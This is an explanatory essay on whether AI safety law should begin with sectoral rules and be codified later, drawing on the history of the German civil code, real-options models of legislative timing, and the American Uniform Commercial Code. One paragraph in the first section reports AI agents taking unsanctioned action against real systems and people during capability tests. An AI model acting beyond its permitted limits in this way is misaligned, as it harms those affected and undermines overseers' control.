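# Should AI safety law start sector by sector and be codified later? Lessons from the history of legal codification

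## What does "sector first, code later" mean for AI safety law?

AI safety law aims to keep artificial intelligence from harming people, whether by misreading an X-ray or by helping someone build a weapon. In 2026 it consists of many separate pieces. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes instruments that governments wrote at different times to regulate different things: a product-safety regulation in the European Union, a data-protection statute and non-binding guidelines in India, a changing set of state statutes in the United States, and administrative provisions in China.

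Lawmakers who want more order disagree about what should come first. Some want the regulators of fields that already use AI, such as medicine, finance and machinery, to start by adapting their own rules. A general law would follow once there was enough experience to write it well. Others want the general law first, because a single AI model can now be used in all of those fields at once. Legislatures have faced this choice before, in fields such as commerce and workplace safety, and their experience is the main evidence on how sector-first plans tend to turn out.

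### The terms

Sectoral law governs one field of activity and applies to AI only within that field. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that reads chest X-rays because the software is a medical device, but it has no authority over a program that screens job applicants. Horizontal law governs AI itself, in whatever field people use it. The EU's AI Act sets the same documentation and human-oversight requirements for high-risk systems in hiring as in credit scoring. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) classifies instruments by subject matter rather than by issuing body, so a regulator with a sectoral mandate can issue a horizontal instrument. The paper maps 101 instruments in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer. Of these instruments, 25 govern a single sector, and ten of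 the jurisdictions have no sectoral instrument.

A general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. For example, one of the GPT models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT may draft a hospital's discharge letters and answer a bank's customers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk", its category for the most powerful models. A model-level duty, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release, falls on the model's developer, not on the hospital or bank that uses the model.

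Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, concerns which government may make a rule, while the choice between sectoral and horizontal law concerns what the rule covers. American debates conflate the two. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the case for waiting is that experience will accumulate, then barring states from legislating removes one of the places where it could accumulate.

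### Three statutes and one fault

Suppose a country has three statutes that touch AI, and each requires the "operator" of a system to report dangerous faults. The Hospital Devices Act defines the operator as the hospital that owns the system, the Consumer Lending Act as the software contractor that configures it, and the Factory Machinery Act as the worker on shift who can switch it off. If one model used in all three settings develops a dangerous fault, the hospital, the contractor and the worker must each report it to a different authority.

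If parliament consolidates these statutes, it gathers them into one text without changing their substance. Lawyers save some time, but the shift worker must still file the report. Codification goes further by replacing the scattered rules with a code, a single enactment that sets out the law of the field systematically, with general principles and shared definitions. Parliament then has to choose who counts as the operator. If it chooses whoever determines what the system does and when, the duty to report moves from the shift worker to the factory's owner. Shifting duties in this way is one reason to expect more resistance to a code than to a consolidation.

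A general duty is a broad obligation that applies where no specific rule does. Here, it would require anyone who deploys an AI system to keep people reasonably safe from it. The duty would cover a school that uses the same model to advise pupils, a use that none of the three statutes mentions. Parliament could put the duty in a code, or enact it alone and leave the three definitions of "operator" as they are.

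Decodification happens when special statutes remove subjects from a code one by one while the code stays in force. For example, ten years after enacting a code, parliament might pass a separate statute for delivery drones with its own definition of "operator", then another for insurers. Schmidt (2012), in *Codification*, an encyclopedia entry on European civil codes, credits the Italian jurist Natalino Irti with the catchword "era of decodification" and gives labour law and consumer protection as examples.

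Schmidt notes that legislatures often label statutes "codes" even when they are neither comprehensive nor systematic. In Washington, "codify" can also mean writing an existing office into statute, which does not produce a code. Obernolte uses the word this way in MeriTalk's *Obernolte bipartisan sector by sector AI regulation is the way forward*, from early 2026, which reports that he wants to "codify" the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that develops tests and standards for AI.

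### Four claims, each of which can fail

Treated as a forecast, "sector first, code later" comes apart into four claims:

1. Sectoral rules produce knowledge that transfers to other sectors.
2. The principles behind the rules of different sectors grow alike.
3. A legislature eventually unifies them.
4. Harm in the coverage gaps stays tolerable in the meantime, a coverage gap being a risk for which no existing regulator has both the authority and the duty to act.

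Knowledge will not transfer between sectors if regulators learn mostly about their own fields. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) gives a reason to expect some of this. A program that predicts equipment failure has little direct effect; the risk comes from how operators read its estimates, how false alarms affect their trust and how maintenance schedules change in response. A factory inspectorate that studies these effects may learn a lot about maintenance but little that other regulators can use. Testing methods, however, may transfer even where findings do not. This is roughly the role Obernolte wants for CAISI, which would give the sectoral agencies a shared "regulatory toolbox".

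Regulators' definitions can also diverge even as each regulator learns from experience. Suppose the hospital regulator and the lending regulator each spend ten years refining their own definition of "operator", issuing guidance on it and winning court cases about it. Each definition would work better than before, but the two would be harder to reconcile. In discussing Britain's reliance on existing regulators, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) treats consistency between their interpretations as something to check, along with whether they have suitable powers and resources.

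The claim about unification needs a deadline, or nothing could refute it. The Catholic Church had a compilation of its law, Gratian's *Decretum*, by about 1150. By the nineteenth century it had some 10,000 norms, many of them hard to reconcile, and it did not promulgate a single code until 1917. The Church did eventually unify its law, but its history is useless as a timetable for AI. Modern legislatures also face their own obstacles, which Schmidt lists as parliaments' lack of expertise, the demands of day-to-day politics, and lobby groups that can stop a promising draft.

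A recent example shows the kind of harmful conduct that sector-by-sector law could miss. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. The events arose while models were being tested, not in a medical device or a loan, so it is hard to say which sectoral regulator should have acted. They establish that such conduct occurs, but it is much harder to estimate how much damage it could do during a decade of waiting for codification.

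The plan works only if all four claims hold. Someone who gives the first an 80 per cent chance, and each later one 80 per cent provided the earlier ones hold, gives the whole plan about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). But some failures are more serious than others. If knowledge does not transfer or principles do not converge, parliament can still write a code, though it will have gained little by waiting. If no unification comes, the country keeps sectoral law for good, which some supporters of sectoral law would accept. Severe harm in a coverage gap is worse than either, since a later code cannot undo it.

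### Who wants which order

The American politicians who argue for sectoral AI law mostly do not promise a code afterwards. The idea of passing sectoral laws first and codifying them later is easier to find in writing on civil codes. Schmidt holds that special statutes often handle new, unexplored areas better at first, and that legislatures can move those areas into the code later. This advice assumes that a code already exists, with concepts the special statutes can borrow in the meantime, and most countries have no such code for AI.

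Obernolte makes the best short case for regulating AI by sector. A model that is unacceptably risky in a pacemaker may be harmless in a video game: "Same model, two different deployments, completely different risk profiles." He adds that the FDA has already issued thousands of permits for AI in medical devices, perhaps the riskiest use of all. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise asks Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. It also asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Together, these requests would leave model development largely without a dedicated rulemaker, although the framework calls for national-security agencies to understand frontier models and plan for the concerns they raise.

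Another argument for starting with sectors is speed, because a regulator can issue guidance and follow up on it without waiting for a legislature. Schwab and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They classed 15 of the 21 provisions in their five financial-sector instruments as enforceable in practice, even though all five are soft law, meaning official guidance that creates no statutory duty. A financial regulator already registers firms and talks to them routinely, so a firm that ignores its guidance can expect questions at the next supervisory contact.

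The argument for regulating AI by sector predates the current models. In May 2021 the computer scientist Patrick Glauner gave evidence on the proposed EU Act to German and French parliamentary committees, later published as *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2022). He argued that existing safety rules already covered critical uses such as aviation and nuclear power, regardless of the mix of hardware and software involved. He also warned that the Act would duplicate requirements for automated lending and that its definition of AI was broad enough to include a program that computes an average. The German AI Association and Bitkom, the federation of German digital companies, also opposed horizontal rules. Glauner's argument assumed that AI is usually a small part of a larger product, which was reasonable at the time. It fits general-purpose models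 poorly, because the model is itself the product and its developer may not know where it will be used.

Park (2023), in *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation*, argued that the systems a horizontal law calls high-risk tend to be in fields that already have strict regulation, so the new law duplicates or contradicts existing rules. For instance, a rule on fair access to loans can conflict with financial rules that balance access against the stability of lenders. But Park did not think sectoral rules would be consistent on their own, and proposed common objectives for each type of AI task, with shared international standards for measuring risk.

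The European Commission originally argued for horizontal AI law by pointing to causes of harm that AI systems share across fields, which Park lists from its impact assessment as opacity, complexity, autonomous behaviour, unpredictability and dependence on data. General-purpose models now provide a better reason, because every system built on a model inherits the capabilities its developer established in training. Schwab and colleagues add that no single application reveals those capabilities, because one model serves many purposes. A hospital regulator could examine a hospital product thoroughly and never learn that the underlying model is good at breaking into computer networks.

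Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes requiring a government licence for every frontier model, which would depend on audits by approved independent auditors. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion article, also calls for federal legislation, but it disputes that state laws form a patchwork, arguing that the states that have acted increasingly set national standards.

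The camps' positions overlap. Obernolte, the leading advocate of sectoral regulation in the House, also supports model-level duties. In July 2026 he sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk for frontier developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* supports a similar division for technical standards, with horizontal standards as a shared base and sectoral "profiles" that add, for example, clinical metrics and thresholds. People who hold this mixed view still have to settle how much general law must exist before the sectoral work begins.

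### What history can test, and where it misleads

Older fields of law can test the four claims in a modest way. A single field where scattered rules stayed scattered for a century is enough to disprove the claim that such rules always become more alike. A well-documented success can show who unified the rules, what prompted them and how long they took. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats historical comparison as a critical policy tool, alongside modelling and simulation. It draws on the conduct of oil and tobacco companies but states that it is not suggesting AI companies share their motives.

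Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that such comparisons can be useful even when the two are not closely alike. For example, a comparison can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI, and why. She also lists the standard warnings about learning from history: we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise, a single case is a sample of one, and the record may be biased.

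The bias is easy to see with codes, because anyone who judged by the famous ones alone would badly overestimate how often unification succeeds. The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers from the American states that drafts statutes for all of them to adopt, has produced more than 300 acts. Its *Acts Overview* highlights some of the most widely adopted, beginning with the Uniform Commercial Code. Readers have to look elsewhere for the others, for example in *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission* (Gary, 2018). No state enacted the Uniform Statute of Limitations Act of 1937, and only Wisconsin enacted the Uniform Marital Property Act. In 2011 the commission withdrew a revision of the Uniform Commercial Code's articles on sales and leases after no state had enacted it in eight years.

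The successes are not a random sample either. Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, found that states tend to adopt the commission's proposals where a cost-benefit analysis favours uniformity. The fields that now have a uniform law may have been those where uniformity was worthwhile. Their success is weak evidence for a forecast about AI, where people still disagree about how valuable uniformity would be.

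The history of a field also doesn't show what would have happened if the code had come first. Germany unified its commercial law in 1861 and adopted a national civil code only in 1896. Schmidt attributes this sequence to a lack of national legislative power, so the Germans had not chosen to wait and learn. We can't know whether adopting a civil code in 1861 would have been worse.

History offers the least support for the claim about tolerable harm. Regulators count the injuries that fall under their own rules. Where no regulator's rules apply, there may be nobody with a duty to count, so few recorded injuries could mean either little harm or little reporting.

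## What is gained and lost by waiting to write a general code?

In 1814, after Napoleon's defeat, two German law professors disagreed over whether Germany should have a civil code. Anton Thibaut of Heidelberg wanted one at once for all the German states. Friedrich Carl von Savigny of Berlin replied that German legal scholarship was not ready to write a good one. Their exchange is the classic dispute about whether to legislate now or wait until more is known. Germany's civil code took effect in 1900, so we can compare their arguments with what happened. Stern (1914), in *Thibaut und Savigny*, reprinted both pamphlets for the centenary with an account of what followed.

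### Thibaut's case for a code at once

Thibaut's pamphlet required any body of law to be clear and complete, and to suit the people who live under it. He thought no German territory had law that came halfway to meeting either requirement. Local statutes left out so much that courts had to take at least ninety answers in a hundred from Roman or canon law. The surviving manuscripts of the Roman texts differed from one another and no version was official, so scholars were still arguing about the wording.

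Thibaut's best argument was against the claim that different places needed different laws to fit local conditions. He thought the rules on inheritance without a will had almost nothing to do with local conditions, yet he estimated that Germany had a thousand or more versions of them. The University of Kiel needed a separate lecture course for those of Schleswig and Holstein alone, while the Austrian code had settled the matter for a whole empire in a few articles. He attributed the differences to lawmakers who had never consulted each other.

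If Thibaut was right, time alone will not bring scattered rules together, and a legislature that repeals them destroys little of value. He did allow exceptions for matters such as peasant landholdings. Stern reports that he expected the whole job to take two to four years.

### Savigny's reply

In his answer, published that October, Savigny argued that law grows as a language does, first out of the shared convictions of a people and later through the work of its jurists. He granted that a code could make the law more certain, but only if it was excellent. Because no list of cases could be complete, its drafters would have to know the law's leading principles well enough to derive answers from them. He thought German jurists could not yet do this and lacked even one good book that set out the law in force as a system.

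In the meantime, he proposed that legislatures settle disputed points and record customs, and that Prussia and Austria keep the codes they had. He also wanted universities to train jurists everywhere in the same legal science, which he thought would unify the law better than a statute could.

He also doubted that the right moment to write a code would ever come. A people whose law is young or in decline, he argued, cannot write an excellent one. Only jurists at the height of legal learning could, and they already manage well without a code. They would be writing it for less able successors, and few generations take that trouble for their grandchildren.

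The paradox holds only if good jurists remove every reason for having a code, and Stern names some that remain. Different laws hamper trade between two territories however learned their judges are, and a state has a political interest in giving all its citizens the same law. Stern adds that Savigny had a perfect code in mind, which nobody will ever write. An ordinary code only has to be better than the law it replaces. Different laws can also hamper trade in AI. However well the hospital and lending regulators know their fields, a developer that supplies both hospitals and lenders still has to satisfy two definitions of "operator".

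### Eighty-two years later

Much of the delay that followed was for the political reason Schmidt identifies, not a scholarly one. The empire founded in 1871 gained power over the whole of civil law only in December 1873. Preparing the code, the Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch or BGB, then took 22 years. It is dated 18 August 1896 and came into force on 1 January 1900.

The scholarship did arrive in the meantime, much of it from Savigny's own school. In 1840 he began publishing an eight-volume system of contemporary Roman law. His successors, known as Pandectists after the Roman compilation they studied, turned the Roman sources into an ordered set of concepts, and one of them, Bernhard Windscheid, helped draft the code. Zimmermann's *Codification* (2012) explains Savigny's position of 1814 by the kind of code he wanted. It was to make recourse to other sources unnecessary, which required a system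 of principles that scholars had to develop first.

On this account the delay looks like a vindication. But other countries took much less time, as Zimmermann's figures show:

| Code | Preparation | What the drafters could build on |
|---|---|---|
| France, 1804 | hardly more than 10 years | much older treatises by Domat and Pothier |
| Austria, 1811 | 58 years | Roman law as natural-law writers had reworked it |
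| Switzerland, Code of Obligations, 1881 | 13 years | the Zurich code and a German draft |
| Germany, 1896 | 22 years | Pandectist scholarship |
| EU sales law, proposed 2011 | about 1½ years | recent model rules that few had tested |

Each of the four national codes drew on a written system, so Savigny was right that drafters need one. But the French code was already ten years old when he wrote in 1814. Its drafters had relied on authors long dead, and it later served as a model for the Netherlands, Italy, Portugal and Spain. Nobody can say whether German drafters could have done as well with the books they had then. Two years later, Savigny remarked that no one would seriously claim a code would have come about if its opponents had kept quiet.

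It is also unclear whether Savigny was predicting "not yet" or "never". If he meant "not yet", the BGB fits his forecast fairly well. Stern argues that he meant something closer to "never". Three contemporaries read him that way, and Savigny gave one of them his highest praise without correcting the reading. He did write elsewhere that a code could do much good under certain conditions. But if Stern is right, the success of the BGB refutes Savigny's prediction, even though his own school supplied the code's concepts.

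How the German jurists used the wait matters more for a sector-first plan than how long it lasted. The Pandectists studied Roman law, which courts in many territories applied where local law had no rule, so their findings were general from the start rather than assembled territory by territory. The experience of separate AI regulators would be more like the local statutes that Thibaut complained about. The German case therefore supports waiting only where somebody works in the meantime on what the sectors have in common. German judges could also rely on Roman law to fill gaps until a code was written. A country with only sectoral AI rules and ordinary liability law has less to fall back on while it waits.

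The code was also incomplete, despite its long preparation. The drafters left out an 1871 statute that made railways strictly liable for personal injuries and an 1894 statute on sales by instalment. Both dealt with newer problems of industrial life, which the drafters regarded as special subjects. Zimmermann traces the later separation of consumer law from general contract law to the same habit of leaving special subjects out of the code.

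Legislatures can also wait too long. Savigny thought it was too early for a code, while Smits (2014), in *On the vocation of our age against codification*, argues that it is now too late. He thinks a code's most important function is to tell people what the law is, and that national codes now do this badly. A person's legal position also depends on EU directives, international conventions, corporate codes of conduct and technical standards, and no single national text can include them all. If this holds for AI too, each year of separate rule-making adds sources that a later code must either absorb or leave in place. But Smits shows only that codes have become a poorer guide to the law. Legislatures still write them, and he lists new ones in the Netherlands, Quebec, Estonia and Romania since 1992. Zimmermann reports wide agreement that the older national codes have served their countries well.

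Zimmermann is much less hopeful about a code of contract law for the whole EU. It would have no common language, no supreme court for private law and too little shared scholarship behind it. He also sees no sense of crisis that would make a code seem indispensable. That last condition is troubling for AI safety, because if a general law requires a crisis, it will come only after the kind of harm it should have prevented.

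### Putting a price on waiting

Thibaut and Savigny had no method for comparing what lawmakers learn by waiting with what is lost. Economists later adapted one from finance. Someone who can postpone an irreversible investment holds a "real option", and gives it up by investing. Livermore (2013) applies this idea to offshore oil. He argues that officials often treat a drilling decision as now or never, and so ignore what they could learn about prices, extraction costs and social harm by waiting.

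Parisi and colleagues applied the same reasoning to legislation in 2004. In their model, a law is an investment whose benefits are uncertain and arrive over time. The legislature can choose when to act, but it cannot recover the resources it spends at the start if the law proves useless. According to Fagan and Khan's *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, the model favours delay when the resources spent on lawmaking cannot be recovered, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the value of having the rule is rising, and its short-term benefits are small.

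In this example with invented numbers, a law costs 100 and is equally likely to yield either 30 a year for ever or 2 a year for ever, starting on enactment. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a yield of 1 a year for ever, starting today, is worth 11, so the good case is worth 330 and the bad case 22.

- Enacting now is worth half of 330 plus half of 22, minus the cost of 100, which makes 76.
- Suppose that waiting a year reveals which case holds. The legislature then enacts only in the good case, for a net gain of 230. Half of that is 115, and discounting it by one year gives about 104.5.

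Waiting is better by about 28.5, even though passing the law immediately would have produced a net gain on average. Delay alone loses about 7, because the legislature forgoes a year of the law's benefits and saves only a little by spending later. But avoiding the bad case, in which the legislature would have spent 100 on a law worth 22, gains about 35.5.

The result depends heavily on how fast the legislature learns. If the answer takes four years to emerge, waiting is worth 78.5, barely more than writing the code now, but if it takes five, waiting is worth about 71 and is the worse choice. Someone who wants to wait for experience with AI should therefore be able to say what the legislature will learn and roughly when.

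### When the harm cannot be undone

The figure of 28.5 already accounts for the yield that the legislature forgoes during the year, but not for a disaster that the law would have prevented. If waiting adds more than about 28.5 in expected harm from such disasters, enacting now is better.

Even a small chance of a very large loss can make waiting the worse choice. A one per cent chance of losing 3,000 during the year is an expected loss of 30, and so is a one in a thousand chance of losing 30,000. Either would be enough if the law were certain to prevent the loss. If the law would work only half the time, the chance of the loss would have to be about twice as high.

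Whether a harm is reversible matters as well as its size. After a reversible harm, the legislature can compensate the victims and enact the law with better information. If the harm is irreversible, that information comes too late to prevent the loss. Irreversibility also limits how far Livermore's reasoning applies to AI. When officials delay an oil lease, the drilling waits too. When a legislature delays an AI law to keep its options open, developers continue to build and release models, and some of the steps they take may be impossible to reverse.

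The calculation does not settle who is right, because nobody has a good record for estimating the chance of such a loss. With the loss set at 3,000, a person who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent should wait, and a person who puts it at 2 per cent should not. They also need to agree on whether the law would work, because an early law that misses the danger does not prevent the loss. A law written too early also has drawbacks of its own.

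Fagan and Khan build the race between law and crisis into the model itself. A crisis arrives at an unknown date. If a preventive law is in force by then, people keep part of their well-being, and if not, their well-being falls to zero and stays there. The law also makes a later crisis less likely, by a share θ that depends on how much people have invested in precautions. When the cost of precautions is θ²/2, a later starting date t for the law changes θ as follows:

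dθ/dt = −(1/r)(u − u₁)e^(−rt) f(t)

Here r is the discount rate, u is well-being before a crisis, u₁ is the lower level after a crisis with the law in place, and f(t) is the probability density of a crisis at date t. The right-hand side is negative, so people take fewer precautions the later the law will start. A late law may therefore start after the crisis, and it is also less effective if it starts before. The best starting date is earlier than it would be if people's precautions did not depend on the date.

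Fagan and Khan have sea walls and bank rescues in mind, and assume that citizens and lawmakers want the same thing. AI developers want safety but also gain from moving fast, so the result applies only partly to AI. A fixed date for new duties might lead one company to expand its testing early and another to rush out a release before the deadline.

### Learning by legislating

In the model so far, the legislature learns by watching. Parisi and colleagues extend it to a legislature that also learns from having a law in force, which gives it a reason to act sooner. Listokin (2008) treats policymaking as a search among alternatives and argues that trying a policy is a better way to learn about it than indirect study.

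A sectoral law can be a trial of this kind. Keep the numbers from the example, but suppose lawmakers learn nothing by waiting a year. Waiting is then worth only 69, less than the 76 from enacting the general law at once. Now add a sectoral law that costs 20, yields half as much as the general law for one year, and reveals which case holds. Its expected yield is 8, so on its own it loses 12. But it leads to the informed decision worth 104.5, so the plan as a whole is worth about 92.5, more than either alternative.

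That calculation assumes that what regulators learn in one sector holds for the others. If it doesn't, the plan is worth about 57, less than either alternative. The sectoral start beats an immediate general law only if the chance that its lesson transfers is above about 53 per cent. Different numbers would change this threshold. For instance, a review clause could raise it by making an early general law easier to correct.

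In a second extension, Parisi and colleagues let politicians' own time preferences affect the choice. A legislator who faces an election soon bears the burden of writing a code now and leaves most of the benefit to others. Savigny made much the same point with his comparison to winter stores. Given these incentives, a legislature may keep waiting long after waiting has stopped being worthwhile.

### Precise rules and broad ones

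The best time to enact a law also depends on how precise it is. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) found that precision raises the value of waiting, and a later version of the paper states the corollary that the less precise a law is, the shorter the delay should be. A duty to take reasonable care can survive a change in technology, but a rule that applies above 10²⁶ training operations may need rewriting as soon as developers can get the same capability with less computation.

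Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, ask how precise a law should be in the first place. Leaving aside some secondary terms, their lawmaker chooses the level of detail s that maximises

N·V(s, ω) − F(s) − N·C(s)

where N is how often people apply the law, V its value each time, ω the speed at which it goes out of date, F the cost of writing it and C the cost of deciding a case under it. Detail costs more to write but makes each case cheaper to decide. It therefore pays when cases are frequent, and when specialised courts decide them. It pays less when the field is changing fast, or when the drafters have to fit the new law around a lot of existing legislation. That last result is awkward for a sector-first plan, because every sectoral statute adds to what a later code must fit around.

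As evidence, Fon and Parisi count the provisions in three civil codes. The French code of 1804, written when industry was creating new kinds of accident, had five provisions on liability for wrongful harm, while the German code had thirty. Provisions on property rose from 194 in the French code to 442 in the German one, as property law became more stable after the end of feudalism. The pattern fits the model, but the number of provisions is a crude measure of detail, and with only three codes it is easy to explain each difference afterwards. Fon and Parisi themselves advise caution in drawing recommendations from the model.

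For a fast-changing field, these results suggest enacting a broad duty early and adding detail as practice settles. A plan that starts with precise sectoral rules and ends with broad principles reverses that order. The results don't rule out early sectoral rules. The FDA, for example, often applies its device rules to AI and has specialists to do it, so it has good reason to write those rules in detail. But nothing in the models requires lawmakers to delay the broad duty until the FDA has finished.

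A legislature could accept Savigny's case for delaying a code and still enact a general duty of care now. Savigny would probably have objected that broad principles are the hardest part of the law to get right, but he meant principles from which a jurist can derive everything else, and those may well take decades. A general duty of care requires much less. The French drafters governed a whole field with five articles and left the courts to work out the rest.

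A broad duty has a different weakness, because judges usually work out what it means after something has gone wrong. This is tolerable for road accidents, which are frequent and mostly limited in scale, but a ruling on what reasonable care would have required comes too late to prevent an irreversible disaster. An early general duty is useful against such disasters only if some authority can enforce it before the harm occurs.

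## How did American commercial law turn separate statutes into one code?

The American Uniform Commercial Code is a closer test of a sector-first plan than the German civil code, which drew on scholarship that was general from the start. The American drafters began with separate statutes that courts had been applying for decades. Their code covers subjects including sales, cheques, bank collections, warehouse receipts and loans secured on goods. Because it is state law, each legislature had to enact it separately, and nearly all enacted nearly all of it. But the process took most of a century, and the drafters gave up most of their consumer protections.

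### Seven acts, unevenly adopted

The Uniform Law Commission began work in 1892, partly to give the states the same commercial law. It drafted a separate act for each subject, starting with negotiable instruments, which are cheques, promissory notes and similar documents that one holder can pass on to another. Fifteen states had enacted the first act by December 1900, when the dean of Harvard Law School attacked it in print, according to *The Uniform Commercial Code Comes of Age*. Six more commercial acts followed.

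| Uniform act | Year | States and territories that had enacted it by about 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiable Instruments Law | 1896 | every state, most territories |
| Sales Act | 1906 | 37 |
| Warehouse Receipts Act | 1906 | every state, most territories |
| Bills of Lading Act | 1909 | 32, and Congress in a varied form |
| Stock Transfer Act | 1909 | every state, most territories |
| Conditional Sales Act | 1918 | 12 |
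| Trust Receipts Act | 1933 | 27 |

Most of the dates come from the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code*, a short official history. The counts come from Frederick Beutel's *The Proposed Uniform (?) Commercial Code Should Not Be Adopted In Ohio* (1953), which opposed the Code. The three acts that every state adopted dealt with documents that change hands, often across state lines. Far fewer states adopted the two acts on lending against goods. A plausible reason is that a shop's stock mostly stays in one state, so that state had less need to match its neighbours' laws.

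The acts were also inconsistent with one another. A law teacher named McKeehan compared four of them and complained that they treated similar documents differently for no good reason. Samuel Williston, who had drafted several of the acts himself, granted in *Uniform Commercial Acts* that the comparison was useful. In *Problems of Codifying Security Law*, Karl Llewellyn, the Columbia professor who became the Code's chief drafter, blamed the commission's method of working out the acts one at a time, "with consequent clashes of theory and uncovered gaps".

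That is discouraging for anyone who expects AI rules to converge by themselves. A single organisation had sponsored all seven acts, and its whole purpose was to make laws uniform. Regulators who write AI rules for their own fields usually have no common sponsor and don't have uniformity as their goal.

### A shop borrows against its stock

The law was at its worst for loans secured on goods. A secured lender has a claim on particular property and so gets paid from it before the borrower's other creditors. By the 1940s American law offered several ways to create such a claim, each with its own history:

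- In a pledge, the lender took possession of the goods.
- In a chattel mortgage, the borrower kept the goods and mortgaged them, much as one mortgages a house.
- In a conditional sale, a seller delivered goods on credit but kept title to them until the buyer had paid.
- With a trust receipt, a bank typically paid the manufacturer and took title, and the dealer held the goods for the bank until it sold them.
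- In an assignment of accounts, a business made over the debts that its customers owed it.

Suppose that in 1948 a shop wants to borrow $6,000 from a bank against forty refrigerators. Under a pledge, the bank would lock up the refrigerators, and the shop couldn't easily sell them. A chattel mortgage has to describe each refrigerator, and the bank has to record it locally. But the shop's stock changes every week, and in many states a lender can't take security over changing stock. A conditional sale suits a manufacturer selling on credit better than a bank lending money.

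The bank therefore chooses a trust receipt. It files a general notice at a central state office and has the shop sign a list of the individual refrigerators in each delivery. When the shop sells one on credit, the customer's debt falls under the law on assigned accounts, which in some states requires no public notice. Anyone else considering a loan to the shop has many places to search. According to the official comment on Article 9, reprinted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, a single state might keep half a dozen filing systems, some by county and some statewide.

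Now the shop goes bankrupt. It owes the bank $6,000 and its other creditors $14,000, and its stock sells for $8,000. If the bank's security is good, the bank gets its $6,000 back and the others share the remaining $2,000, about 14 cents for each dollar they are owed.

But suppose the shop had bought the refrigerators with its own money and borrowed against them a week later. A court might then decide that the shop had mortgaged its own goods, whatever the document was called. The bank never recorded a chattel mortgage, so its security would be void against the other creditors. The bank and the other creditors would share the $8,000 at 40 cents on the dollar, and the bank would get $2,400. It would lose $3,600 because it used the wrong label, even though it had given public notice of its claim. The official comment describes many cases of this kind.

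The labels did not separate borrowers sensibly either. Llewellyn's example was a $40,000 refrigerating plant that a brewery had bought by conditional sale. In states with the uniform act, a seller who foreclosed on the plant had to follow steps meant to protect a family buying a $400 refrigerator. In states without the act, sellers could hold the family to contract terms that lawyers had devised for breweries.

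### One concept in place of the labels

Article 9 of the Code replaced all these devices with one concept, the "security interest". The article applies to any transaction that the parties intend as security over personal property, whatever they call it. They may still sign a document headed "trust receipt", but their rights no longer depend on the heading or on who holds title. A seller who delivers goods and "keeps title" until the buyer pays has only a security interest.

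Under Article 9, the bank and the shop sign one agreement covering the shop's current and future stock and the money customers will owe for it. The bank files a notice under a single system. If the shop fails, the bank collects its $6,000 regardless of who first paid for the refrigerators.

Article 9 kept many distinctions between kinds of loan, but based them on function. It has special rules for business equipment, inventory, farm products, consumer goods and accounts. A brewery's plant and a family's refrigerator still get different treatment, because one is equipment and the other is a consumer good. A code for AI could likewise keep the differences between the rules for hospitals and lenders that reflect different risks, and drop those that exist only because parliament passed two statutes in different years.

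Part of the new scheme came from experience with one of the old devices. The Trust Receipts Act had used a simple central notice in place of detailed local records. Lenders liked it, and Llewellyn proposed extending it as far as feasible. Lenders had also formed useful habits under older rules. In *Benedict v. Ratner* (1925), the Supreme Court had made a lender's security depend on watching what the borrower did with the money from sales. Llewellyn thought the ruling had helped teach lenders to insist on separate accounts for that money, and that they would keep doing so even if the law stopped requiring it. Both examples show how knowledge gained under one set of rules can prove useful in another, which is what supporters of a sector-first plan hope for.

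Fifty years of separate acts gave Article 9's drafters good material, but the drafters had to find the unifying idea themselves by working out what the security devices had in common. Even after 1940, more than thirty states passed new laws on lending against accounts, and Llewellyn noted that these followed two divergent lines. Homer Kripke, in *The Modernization of Commercial Security Under the Uniform Commercial Code*, described Article 9 as a complete recasting of the earlier legislation, with new concepts in place of the old.

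### Why it happened at all

Much of the rest of the Code was less inventive. Beutel calculated that 63 per cent of it, by volume, reworded five uniform laws that Ohio already had. Courts had been applying some of those laws for half a century, so the drafters could see where judges disagreed and choose an answer. Beutel saw this as a reason to leave the old acts alone, since the courts had worked out what most of them meant. He did not oppose codes in general, and had recommended a complete codification of the uniform commercial laws as early as 1932.

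The drafters also had an organisation that could sustain the work for decades. The commission took on the project in 1940 and in 1942 brought in the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and professors best known for its "restatements" of case law. A charitable foundation paid much of the cost, and law firms, banks and businesses also contributed. Llewellyn drafted with his wife, Soia Mentschikoff, and Grant Gilmore of Yale took a leading part in drafting Article 9.

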